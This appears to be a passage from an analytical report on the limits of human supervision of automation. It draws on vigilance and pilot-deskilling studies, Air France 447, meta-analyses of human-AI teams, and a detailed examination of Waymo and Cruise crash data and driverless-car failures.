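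Even an attentive operator may not be able to judge what the machine is doing, a job Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The plant's owners installed the computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than a person, often using more information. The operator can't check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If the computer was installed because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should decide when the computer is wrong.

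Taking over is also difficult because manual skill fades without practice. Skilled operators bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few small adjustments, but after years of watching, they may handle the controls like beginners. Their knowledge of the plant also becomes harder to recall, and a new operator who has only ever watched may never acquire it. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had learned the job by hand, and that their successors would not have the same skills.

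An operator who takes over also needs to know what the plant is doing. In manually controlled plants, operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how the plant was running. Someone who has to take over in an emergency gets no such preparation, and emergencies require more skill than normal running. The better the automation, the rarer these emergencies are and the less practice the operator gets. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training.

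She expected factories to keep their operators, partly because some tasks would cost too much to automate and partly because the public would not accept dangerous systems with nobody in charge. Her remedies included machines that fail obviously, simulator practice and time at the manual controls in every shift. She acknowledged that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, and suggested teaching general problem-solving methods for such cases.

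*Ironies of Automation* is a short theoretical paper, and Bainbridge did not measure how much worse operators became. Later experiments support some parts of her argument better than others.

### Watching for rare failures

The half-hour limit comes from Norman Mackworth's work for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s. His "clock test", published in 1948, imitated the job of a radar operator. People watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and had to report the occasional double step. Accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement.

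A 10% fall is serious for a radar operator, but it doesn't make monitoring "humanly impossible", as Bainbridge called it. In the first row of the table above, the supervisor catches 80% of the machine's errors. If that falls by a tenth, to 72%, the error rate rises from 0.2% to only about 0.24%. Boredom over a single shift would not make this supervisor useless. That would take automation complacency, which means checking the machine far less than its error rate warrants.

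In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested for this effect with a simple flight simulator on a personal computer. Forty people flew four 30-minute sessions, steering and managing the fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions. They had to notice any malfunction the system missed. For some participants, the system detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

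After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose system varied in reliability. This suggests the first group had learned what to expect from the system and stopped watching it so closely. But when people only had to monitor the system, without the steering and fuel tasks, they detected failures very efficiently whether its reliability varied or not.

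So the participants could watch the system when they had nothing else to do, but failed when other tasks competed for their attention. A machine that rarely fails is easy to neglect. This somewhat strengthens the case for supervision, since an employer could give the supervisor fewer other duties. However, a 30-minute laboratory session is much shorter than a night shift, and a person with little to do may start thinking about something else.

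More experience or a warning to be careful may not help human supervisors much. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency among experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Both groups also showed automation bias, which means accepting a machine's wrong output or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Neither training nor instructions prevented this bias.

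### What pilots forget

The evidence for Bainbridge's claim about fading skills is more mixed. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA with different amounts of automation. The pilots were very experienced, averaging nearly 18,000 hours of flying, but only two said they ever practised with all the main automatic systems off.

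Without the autopilot, the pilots still scanned the instruments and held the aircraft on course reasonably well, with a few more errors in speed and altitude. They did better than Bainbridge's account would suggest, since she expected fine physical control to deteriorate with disuse.

The pilots did much worse at the thinking that manual flying requires. The researchers asked them to navigate an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing with older radio equipment instead of the flight computer. Only one pilot completed all three without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude on the chart. Most could still operate the equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

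Every couple of minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without its guidance. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Some pilots evidently use the time that automation frees to think about unrelated things, rather than about the progress of the flight as intended.

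The study is small, and a correlation can't show that mind wandering caused the skills to decline. The researchers also had no record of how well the same pilots had navigated before they started using flight computers. Still, the results are consistent with deskilling, the loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided after a machine has taken it over. They also suggest that occasionally flying by hand for a few minutes would maintain the wrong skills.

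### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, began giving inconsistent readings. In the BEA's *Final Report* (2012), France's air accident investigators concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes. According to the findings quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers switched to "alternate law", a mode with fewer protections against pilot error. The captain had left the cockpit, so two copilots had to take over.

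Their "inappropriate control inputs" destabilised the aircraft. It stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to keep it flying. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The aircraft hit the Atlantic no more than four and a half minutes after leaving cruising flight, according to AeroSafety World (2012), the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine. All 228 people on board died.

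The pilots' difficulty came after the autopilot handed control back, not from a failure to notice that it had. The copilots had to work out what was wrong from instruments that disagreed, in an aircraft that had just lost some of its normal protections. The crash is therefore much closer to Bainbridge's account of taking over than to her account of monitoring.

Casner and colleagues gave their sixteen pilots a similar failure. They blocked the simulated probes so that every airspeed reading was wrong, and secretly switched off the system that would have announced the fault. All sixteen pilots noticed a problem, and fifteen diagnosed it. Yet fifteen also followed the false readings until they set off the stall warning. Eight pilots set it off no more than twice before they resolved the problem, but the other eight set it off 4 to 13 times. These pilots flew for airlines other than Air France,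 and half of them struggled too, so the accident is hard to blame on two unusually bad pilots.

The errors began before the flight. AVweb reports that Airbus and Air France already knew the probes had shortcomings, and that work to modify the aircraft had begun two days before the crash. EASA, the European regulator, had studied earlier cases of icing and decided not to make the change compulsory. The pilots' training had met the regulations. The Institute of Medicine would call these latent errors and the copilots' actions active errors.

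Supporters of human supervision can fairly reply that removing the pilots would not have saved this aircraft, because no other automated system on board was ready to fly it once the autopilot disconnected. Accident reports also leave out the crews who deal with blocked probes and land safely, so we can't work out from accident counts what share of failures pilots catch.

### When a person makes a better machine worse

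Researchers can count both successes and failures in an experiment. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's output.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39). If only accuracy mattered, it would usually have been better to let the stronger of the two work alone.

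Combining people with AI beat either alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations when the people were better than the AI, but it did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54, when the AI was better.

In a companion to the bird experiment, participants from the same pool used the same kind of interface to spot fake hotel reviews, with software that was again right 73% of the time. People alone were right 55% of the time, and people with the software 69%. Adding a person to the software therefore raised the error rate from 27% to 31% for reviews, whereas it cut the rate from 27% to 10% for birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the machine is wrong. That would explain the pattern, but they did not test it directly.

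The case for automating a task is strongest when the machine does it better than people, but those are also the tasks in which a human supervisor is most likely to add errors. Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or its confidence level, made no significant difference.

There are good reasons not to apply the averages directly to a cockpit or a hospital. The machines in these two examples were wrong about a quarter of the time, far more often than anyone would tolerate in an autopilot. Some experiments tested doctors, but others tested students or people recruited online, and effects varied enormously between experiments. A supervisor who spoils several minor decisions but prevents one disaster may lower average accuracy and still improve safety. An experiment that includes only the kinds of cases the software was built for can't test how well people handle unexpected ones.

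More recent AI has not reversed the result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, reviewed 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most of the experiments did not test the AI alone.

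The same three researchers designed both reviews, so the update is not an independent check. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The two reviews also have different findings on explanations. In the newer one, people improved more when the AI explained its answer.

The update also found better results where people and AI did different parts of a task, instead of one checking the other's work. The earlier review had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Even the newer finding is exploratory, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. It still suggests an alternative to having a person watch a machine do everything. But Bainbridge had warned that giving people and machines the tasks each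 does best is not enough. If the machine takes the easy parts of a job, the person may lose the practice and up-to-date knowledge of the situation that they need for the hard parts.

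## Crash rates of driverless cars

The crash rate of driverless taxis shows how well a machine drives with no supervisor in the car and only occasional remote assistance. The best independent figures come from an IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues of Waymo's cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, the cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. The ratio is 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40), which is the 68% reduction cited earlier.

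The human rate is based on about 900,000 crash involvements over 222 billion miles, while Waymo's is based on 64 crash involvements. The most debatable part of the comparison is how the researchers arrived at those 64.

### From 1,692 reports to 64 crashes

American companies must report crashes involving automated vehicles to NHTSA under a rule called the Standing General Order. By the end of 2024, they had filed 1,692 records for Level 4 vehicles. Many were duplicates, because companies sent in updates and two firms often reported the same crash, as General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise did. The records covered 977 separate incidents.

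Teoh and colleagues then removed 239 incidents that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, or that weren't crashes, such as a parking barrier coming down on a car. They also removed two with no usable description, which left 736.

The three researchers then applied the reasonable-person test described earlier to each incident, using the company's own account. At least two had to agree, and all three discussed the cases still in dispute. An airbag deployment always counted, but a complaint of pain usually didn't if the person then left the scene. The researchers didn't rely on repair costs or towing, because a light knock can break an expensive sensor and leave a driverless car unable to move.

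Of the 736 incidents, 80 were confidently judged to be ones people would have reported, and another 79 to be ones people might have reported. The count includes both groups, which make up 22% of the total. Waymo accounted for 89 of these 159 crashes, and 64 of Waymo's happened with no human driver in the car.

The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement that 308 of the 372 incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars were too minor to be police-reportable. Counting all 372 gives a rate of about 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate. To match the human rate, the cars would have needed about 203 police-reportable crashes, so the researchers would have to be wrong about 139 of the 308 incidents they excluded.

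The reports also record whether the police were involved, which allows a rough check. Police were involved in 68% of the incidents that the researchers were confident about, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the dismissed ones. It is doubtful that these shares show generous counting, as Teoh and colleagues believe, because the dismissed group is so large that the shares imply about 180 incidents with police involvement, more than the 159 the researchers counted. However, police may take an interest in a scrape just because it involves a robotaxi. If the same shares apply to Waymo's driverless cars, counting every incident with police involvement would give about 83 crashes, a rate still 59% below the human one.

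A second reading of the reports gives a similar result. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint, used a language model to apply a written version of the reasonable-person test to a set of incidents chosen to match the IIHS set. The model put 26.8% of them in the "yes" or "maybe" groups, compared with the researchers' 21.6%. Raising Waymo's count by the same proportion gives about 79 crashes and a reduction of 61%.

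### City by city

| City | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

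The Austin result is very weak evidence, since one fewer crash would have made Waymo's rate there almost half the human rate. Phoenix matters much more because Waymo drove over half of its miles there. Arizona's low reporting threshold of $300 in property damage may inflate the human rate and make Waymo look safer by comparison. But that threshold shouldn't affect crashes that injure someone, and Waymo's rate for those in Phoenix was 81% lower than the human rate.

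Human drivers also spread their miles across the four cities differently from Waymo, with far more of them in Los Angeles. Weighting each city's human crash rate by Waymo's mileage there changes the overall reduction only from 68% to 67%.

### Who hits whom

In two-vehicle collisions, Waymo's cars ran into the car ahead 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. The first result is based on two crashes, but the confidence interval for the ratio of Waymo's crash rate to the human rate (0.02 to 0.37) is still well below 1. The second is based on 13 crashes, and its interval (0.35 to 1.03) just includes 1, which would mean no difference.

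This is roughly what we would expect from a machine that never looks away from the road. It can nearly always avoid hitting the car in front, but it has much less control over whether an inattentive driver hits it from behind. Some people worry that driverless cars brake abruptly and cause others to hit them. If Waymo's cars did this often, they should be hit more often than cars driven by people, and there is no sign of that here.

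Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was the main contributor to 5 of the 64 crashes and may have been for another 5. These judgements are less secure than the crash count because the company wrote the accounts of the crashes. Jang's results support this caution. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party, but the language model identified this in only 7 when given just the companies' descriptions.

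Jang therefore used the recorded points of contact for the main analysis of rear-end crashes. In the more serious of these crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle from behind about once for every eight times they were hit from behind. Human drivers hit and are hit equally often, since every rear-end crash involves one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers far more miles. Waymo (2026) announced the latest release on 24 September, with data to the end of June 2026. By then its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas, including Atlanta. The table compares the crashes its cars had with those Waymo would expect average human drivers to have over the same distance.

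| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

The two counts in the first row are calculated from Waymo's headline figures of "95% fewer" and "55 fewer" crashes. The unrounded reduction is 94.82%, so the expected number of crashes is 55 ÷ 0.9482, or about 58, and the actual number is 58 − 55, or 3. The figures for individual cities imply that two of the three crashes were in the San Francisco area and one was in Phoenix.

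The count of three crashes could easily have been one or six by chance. It is consistent with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over this distance. If the human figure is right, the true reduction is between about 85% and 99%.

Earlier releases gave similar results. Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries at about 170 million miles and 94% fewer at 220 million. But the totals are cumulative, so each release includes all the crashes in the one before it, and the three releases are not separate confirmations.

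Waymo's researchers published the method, with results for 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*). According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, the paper found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. Peer reviewers can check whether a method is sound, but they don't audit a company's mileage.

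In the newest figures, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. The difference was much smaller for rear-end crashes, at 88 compared with an expected 169, and these now make up nearly half of the injury crashes involving Waymo's cars. Waymo doesn't say how many of these were its cars' fault, because it considers fault a legal question. The IIHS results suggest that in most of the rear-end crashes another driver hit the Waymo from behind.

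### Two benchmarks for San Francisco

IIHS and Waymo both report that driverless cars crash less than human drivers, but their results for San Francisco differ. The city had the smallest clear reduction in the IIHS study (35% for all police-reportable crashes) and the largest in Waymo's figures (90% for injury crashes).

Some of the gap is due to the type of crash, since IIHS found a reduction of about 76% in San Francisco for injury crashes alone. Most of the rest is due to the human benchmark. Waymo raises its benchmark for injury crashes to account for the 32% that people never report to the police, and IIHS does not. The table shows injury crashes per million miles with this correction removed, so that the two can be compared.

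| City | Waymo's human benchmark | Same benchmark without the correction | IIHS's human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.44 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.28 |

The IIHS and Waymo figures are almost identical in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is more than three times as high. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, although Waymo's cars kept roughly to San Francisco itself during the study period. Waymo uses the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. These tend to be dense, and dense districts tend to have more crashes per mile.

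Waymo's approach is better in principle, because a taxi in central San Francisco should be compared with other cars there. But an error in the San Francisco comparison would strongly affect the overall result, because the city accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles and more than half of the injury crashes Waymo would expect human drivers to have over the same total distance.

Waymo added the location adjustment in late 2024, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). In the same update, it began to include injuries of unknown severity, which can only raise the count for its own cars. So there is no sign that Waymo makes only changes that favor it, but the headline figure still depends on the company's choices.

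A harsh test replaces Waymo's benchmark with the IIHS injury rates in the four cities that both cover. At those rates, human drivers would have had about 380 injury crashes over Waymo's mileage. Waymo's cars had about 175, or 54% fewer. This probably understates the reduction, because the comparison leaves out unreported human crashes and uses quieter suburbs to represent San Francisco.

### Too few miles to count deaths

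A fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but driverless cars have not yet driven enough miles to show this directly. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year and more than 36,000 people die on the roads, or about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, about three people would die over 271 million miles.

The national rate includes motorways and country roads, which Waymo's comparison doesn't cover, so the IIHS data are a closer match. In the urban areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over the 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. This is higher than the national death rate partly because it counts both cars in a two-car collision that kills one person. At that rate, ordinary drivers covering Waymo's 271 million miles would be in about six fatal crashes.

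Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes over the 50 million miles in the IIHS study, but human drivers would be expected to have only about one over that distance. A fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have none about a third of the time.

With six expected, the exact count starts to matter. A fleet no safer than people would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time, so three would prove little. It would have none or one less than 2% of the time. Waymo includes deaths in its category of serious injury or worse but doesn't publish them separately, and says that it hasn't driven enough miles for a meaningful test. Since that category contains only about three crashes, the number of fatal ones could be anywhere from none to three, which is exactly the range in which the conclusion would change. (Waymo also leaves a crash out of the category until it has the police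 report.)

If Waymo's cars halve the rate of fatal crashes, they would need to drive a total of roughly 700 million miles for a 50% chance of detecting the reduction. At the early 2026 pace of about 4 million miles a week, reaching that total would take around two more years.

Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This supports the idea that the cars would prevent deaths, but a simulation of past crashes can't reveal new ways in which the cars might kill people.

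### Mileage, slow streets and empty cars

IIHS is independent of Waymo, but it had to use mileage that Waymo supplied, and exaggerated mileage would make Waymo's cars appear safer than they were. However, the true mileage would have to be only about 16 million miles, instead of the reported 50 million, to cancel out the whole 68% reduction. An exaggeration that large would be hard to hide from investors and city officials, and especially from Waymo's own staff.

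The crash counts are less open to this objection because companies must report crashes by law. Waymo also lists the federal reports behind each of its figures, so outside researchers can check its counts. Reports can still be incomplete. In 2024, NHTSA reached a consent order with Cruise after the company failed to fully report a crash involving a pedestrian.

A more serious objection is that Waymo's cars may have driven in easier conditions. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars stay on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Quartz also says the human drivers were on identical routes, but the match was not that close. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, although the limit was unknown for nearly a quarter of the human crashes. Nobody has mileage figures by speed limit,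 so the researchers couldn't adjust for the difference.

Slow streets make crashes less violent but not necessarily rarer. By Waymo's estimates, human drivers have nearly four times as many serious-injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, a city of wide, fast roads. Some other conditions may also have been harder for Waymo. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers, perhaps because its taxis do a larger share of their driving at night. Waymo's location adjustment partly corrects for these differences by comparing cars in the same districts, but it can't account for the time of day.

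Driverless cars also often travel with nobody inside who could be hurt in a crash. In the 64 crashes Teoh and colleagues studied, about half of the Waymo cars had no occupants. Of the crashes with an empty Waymo, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with a passenger on board.

Jang tried to measure how much empty cars affect the injury comparison across all the companies. Among crashes above a fixed severity threshold, 28% of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66% for human-driven vehicles. The driverless figure rose to 44% when only occupied cars were counted, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. This estimate covers only how often a crash causes injury once it has happened, so it doesn't mean that 42% of the reduction in Waymo's injury rate is illusory.

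The effect on that rate appears modest. If all 64 crashes in the IIHS study had been as likely to cause an injury as the ones with passengers, Waymo's cars would have had about 29 crashes with an injury or an unknown outcome, instead of 21. The reduction compared with human drivers would shrink from 75% to 66%.

Waymo replies that its figures count injuries to anyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles. It also says that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer to the claim that empty cars account for most of the benefit.

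Empty driving adds miles that a private motorist wouldn't have driven. If half of a robotaxi's miles were empty, its crash rate per mile with a passenger would be double its rate per mile driven. Doubling Waymo's ratio of 0.32 gives 0.64, so a trip by robotaxi would still involve about a third fewer crashes than the same trip in a private car. Waymo doesn't publish its actual share of empty miles.

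### Compared with a sober driver in a newer car

Waymo defends including drunk and distracted drivers in its benchmark by saying that the question is how its cars affect existing traffic. That is a fair answer for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but it is less helpful to a sober, attentive person deciding whether to take one.

Nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, so we can only roughly estimate the crash rate for such drivers. In the IIHS analysis of older crashes, Mueller and colleagues attributed a third to incapacitated drivers or to sensing errors alone. Removing a third from the human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles leaves about 2.7, still more than twice Waymo's 1.28. This estimate favors human drivers because it excludes the crashes of drunk and distracted people but includes the miles they drove.

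This also gives a rough value for *k*, the number of other errors a machine makes relative to a person. If *s* is a third and the total is 0.32 of the human total, *k* is 0.32 ÷ 0.67, about 0.48. Waymo's cars seem to have had about half as many crashes as human drivers of the kinds that can't be put down to drink, sleep or poor sensing alone. So they probably have advantages besides tirelessness, and obeying speed limits and leaving more space may matter at least as much. The estimate is crude because the value of *s* comes from tow-away crashes in 2005–2007, and because many of Waymo's crashes were largely due to other drivers.

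Waymo's cars are newer than most cars on the road, many of which lack automatic braking. Insurance claims offer a way to test whether this affects the comparison with human drivers. *Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest-generation human-driven vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024) compared liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims against human drivers. Liability claims come from other people seeking compensation for injury or damage, so the claims reflect responsibility more closely than crash counts do. They also avoid the dispute over which minor crashes a human driver would report to the police.

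In a study by Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, they had 86% and 90% fewer. Newer cars therefore explain very little of the difference, although the study can't separate the effect of a newer car from the effect of the sort of person who buys one. The study also isn't independent evidence, because Waymo took part in it.

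Cyclists are an apparent exception in the IIHS study. Waymo's cars collided with cyclists 19% more often per mile than human drivers did, but this is based on three crashes, and the confidence interval runs from 62% lower to 269% higher, so the result doesn't support a conclusion about cyclists. Waymo's later figures, with 9 injury crashes instead of an expected 65, make a higher risk unlikely, though they come from the company and leave out collisions that hurt nobody.

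Waymo's published comparison excludes motorways, which together with similar roads accounted for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the IIHS data. Waymo has driven a limited number of motorway miles since the IIHS study, but is leaving them out until there are enough to analyse. It has also not shown how its cars cope with regular snow, since none of the five cities gets much.

### Companies without a crash rate

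IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because it had no mileage data from other companies. Of the other police-reportable crashes in its study, 50 involved Cruise, 10 Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, and 10 other companies. Some of these crashes happened with a driver on board.

Crash counts are hard to interpret without mileage. If Zoox's vehicles had driven 2 million miles, ten crashes would be a rate of 5 per million miles, worse than the human average in the IIHS study. Over 10 million miles, the same ten crashes would be a rate of 1 per million, slightly better than Waymo's.

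Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Under the IIHS test, a reasonable person would have reported 35% of Cruise's incidents to the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's. A company can have a high share of serious crashes because it has few minor ones, so these figures do not show that Cruise's cars were more dangerous.

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used figures that companies had filed with a Californian regulator, which covered about 750,000 driverless miles for Cruise in San Francisco. At the human crash rate that IIHS found for the area, people driving that distance would have about two police-reported crashes, so even a large difference between Cruise and human drivers would be hard to detect.

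Jang compared the types of crash that driverless and human-driven cars have, which doesn't require mileage data. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes, at 23–46% of the human share depending on the method. For single-vehicle crashes, the figure was 19–56%. The language model used to classify the crashes matched the official record of the crash type only 74% of the time. Jang's checks suggest that these errors didn't create the single-vehicle result, but the turning result is less certain.

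These shares don't measure how often driverless cars crash, only how. Most of the crashes also involved Waymo cars. When Jang left Waymo out of the rear-end analysis, the other companies' cars still appeared much less likely to strike than to be struck (ratio 0.14), but the confidence interval was wide, from 0 to 0.45.

There is no comparable crash rate for driverless trucks either. Waymo's results are a poor guide to how trucks would perform, because a loaded truck takes much longer to stop than a car and long-distance trucks drive mostly on motorways. Data from Tesla robotaxis that carry a safety monitor can't substitute for driverless data, because those cars are a form of supervised automation.

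The 68% reduction therefore applies to one company's system, on ordinary streets in four warm cities. IIHS president David Harkey says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Another company with different sensors, software or release standards could do much better or much worse. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to make every operator report its mileage by month and place, and to separate the miles driven with a human supervisor from those without one.

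## Driverless failures that crash rates miss

A crash rate counts a failure only if the car is in a collision, so it can miss a driverless taxi that passes a school bus while children are getting on, or one that stops in front of a fire engine. Other failures do count as crashes, but the rate doesn't show that the software did something an attentive driver would never have done.

In some of these failures, the software doesn't recognise an unusual scene, such as a motorway lane closed with cones. In others, it detects everything around the car but misinterprets what has just happened. A human driver can make either error too, but every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so one fault can produce the same error in thousands of cars.

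### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which ran over her and stopped. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering firm, to investigate what the taxi did. Exponent found that the taxi's software had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car before the first collision, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*.

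The software then classified the impact as a collision with the side of the taxi, so the taxi pulled over towards the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The woman was trapped underneath, and the taxi dragged her 20 feet, injuring her severely (Fortune, 2024). Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors behind the manoeuvre: the system failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her and got the car's own position wrong.

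Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, because a car stopped in traffic can cause a second collision. But an attentive driver would have seen the woman land in front of the car, felt the impact and realised that she was probably underneath, even without seeing her there. A human driver might also have hit her, though, as Exponent attributed the first impact to the other car launching her into the taxi's path.

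Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars the following month. It told the regulator that the updated version would have kept the taxi still, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025).

Police can interview a human driver, but here Cruise held the recordings and officials depended on it to explain them. In meetings with regulators, Cruise staff played, or tried to play, a video that showed the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that transmission problems made it hard for regulators to see that part and that staff didn't point it out (ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*). The firm said the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead regulators.

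California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, partly because of this omission. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel also represented General Motors, which owned Cruise, and that the firm's report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors'.

A Waymo car made a similar error in May 2026, with less serious results. An officer directing traffic by hand signalled the car to stop, and it did. Passing vehicles then hid the officer. When the junction looked clear, the car set off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, reports that Waymo found its software did not reliably keep to an officer's instruction once the officer was out of view. In both crashes, the software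 detected a person but failed to take account of them when it could no longer detect them.

### Stopped school buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on and off, and other drivers must wait. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its buses. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that in one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

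NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation of why its cars illegally passed school buses. The company had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car that was correctly waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way.

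The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo had updated all of them by 17 November and knew of no collisions. But The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six similar cases in Atlanta since May, while Waymo dates the first known event from this fault to 22 September. The August release therefore probably doesn't explain all the violations.

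The update didn't end them either. Austin's school police had a video from 1 December of a Waymo passing a bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute. Waymo refused their repeated requests to suspend its service, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo* (2025). It replied that its updated cars were better than human drivers around school buses.

In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had worked, because most of the violations had happened after the update (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo said it had received no citations since March. This is somewhat encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time and a car can illegally pass a bus without receiving a citation.

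### Closed motorway lanes

Waymo's published crash comparison leaves out motorways, where its cars have repeatedly driven into lanes closed for construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had made changes to improve how the cars responded to closures.

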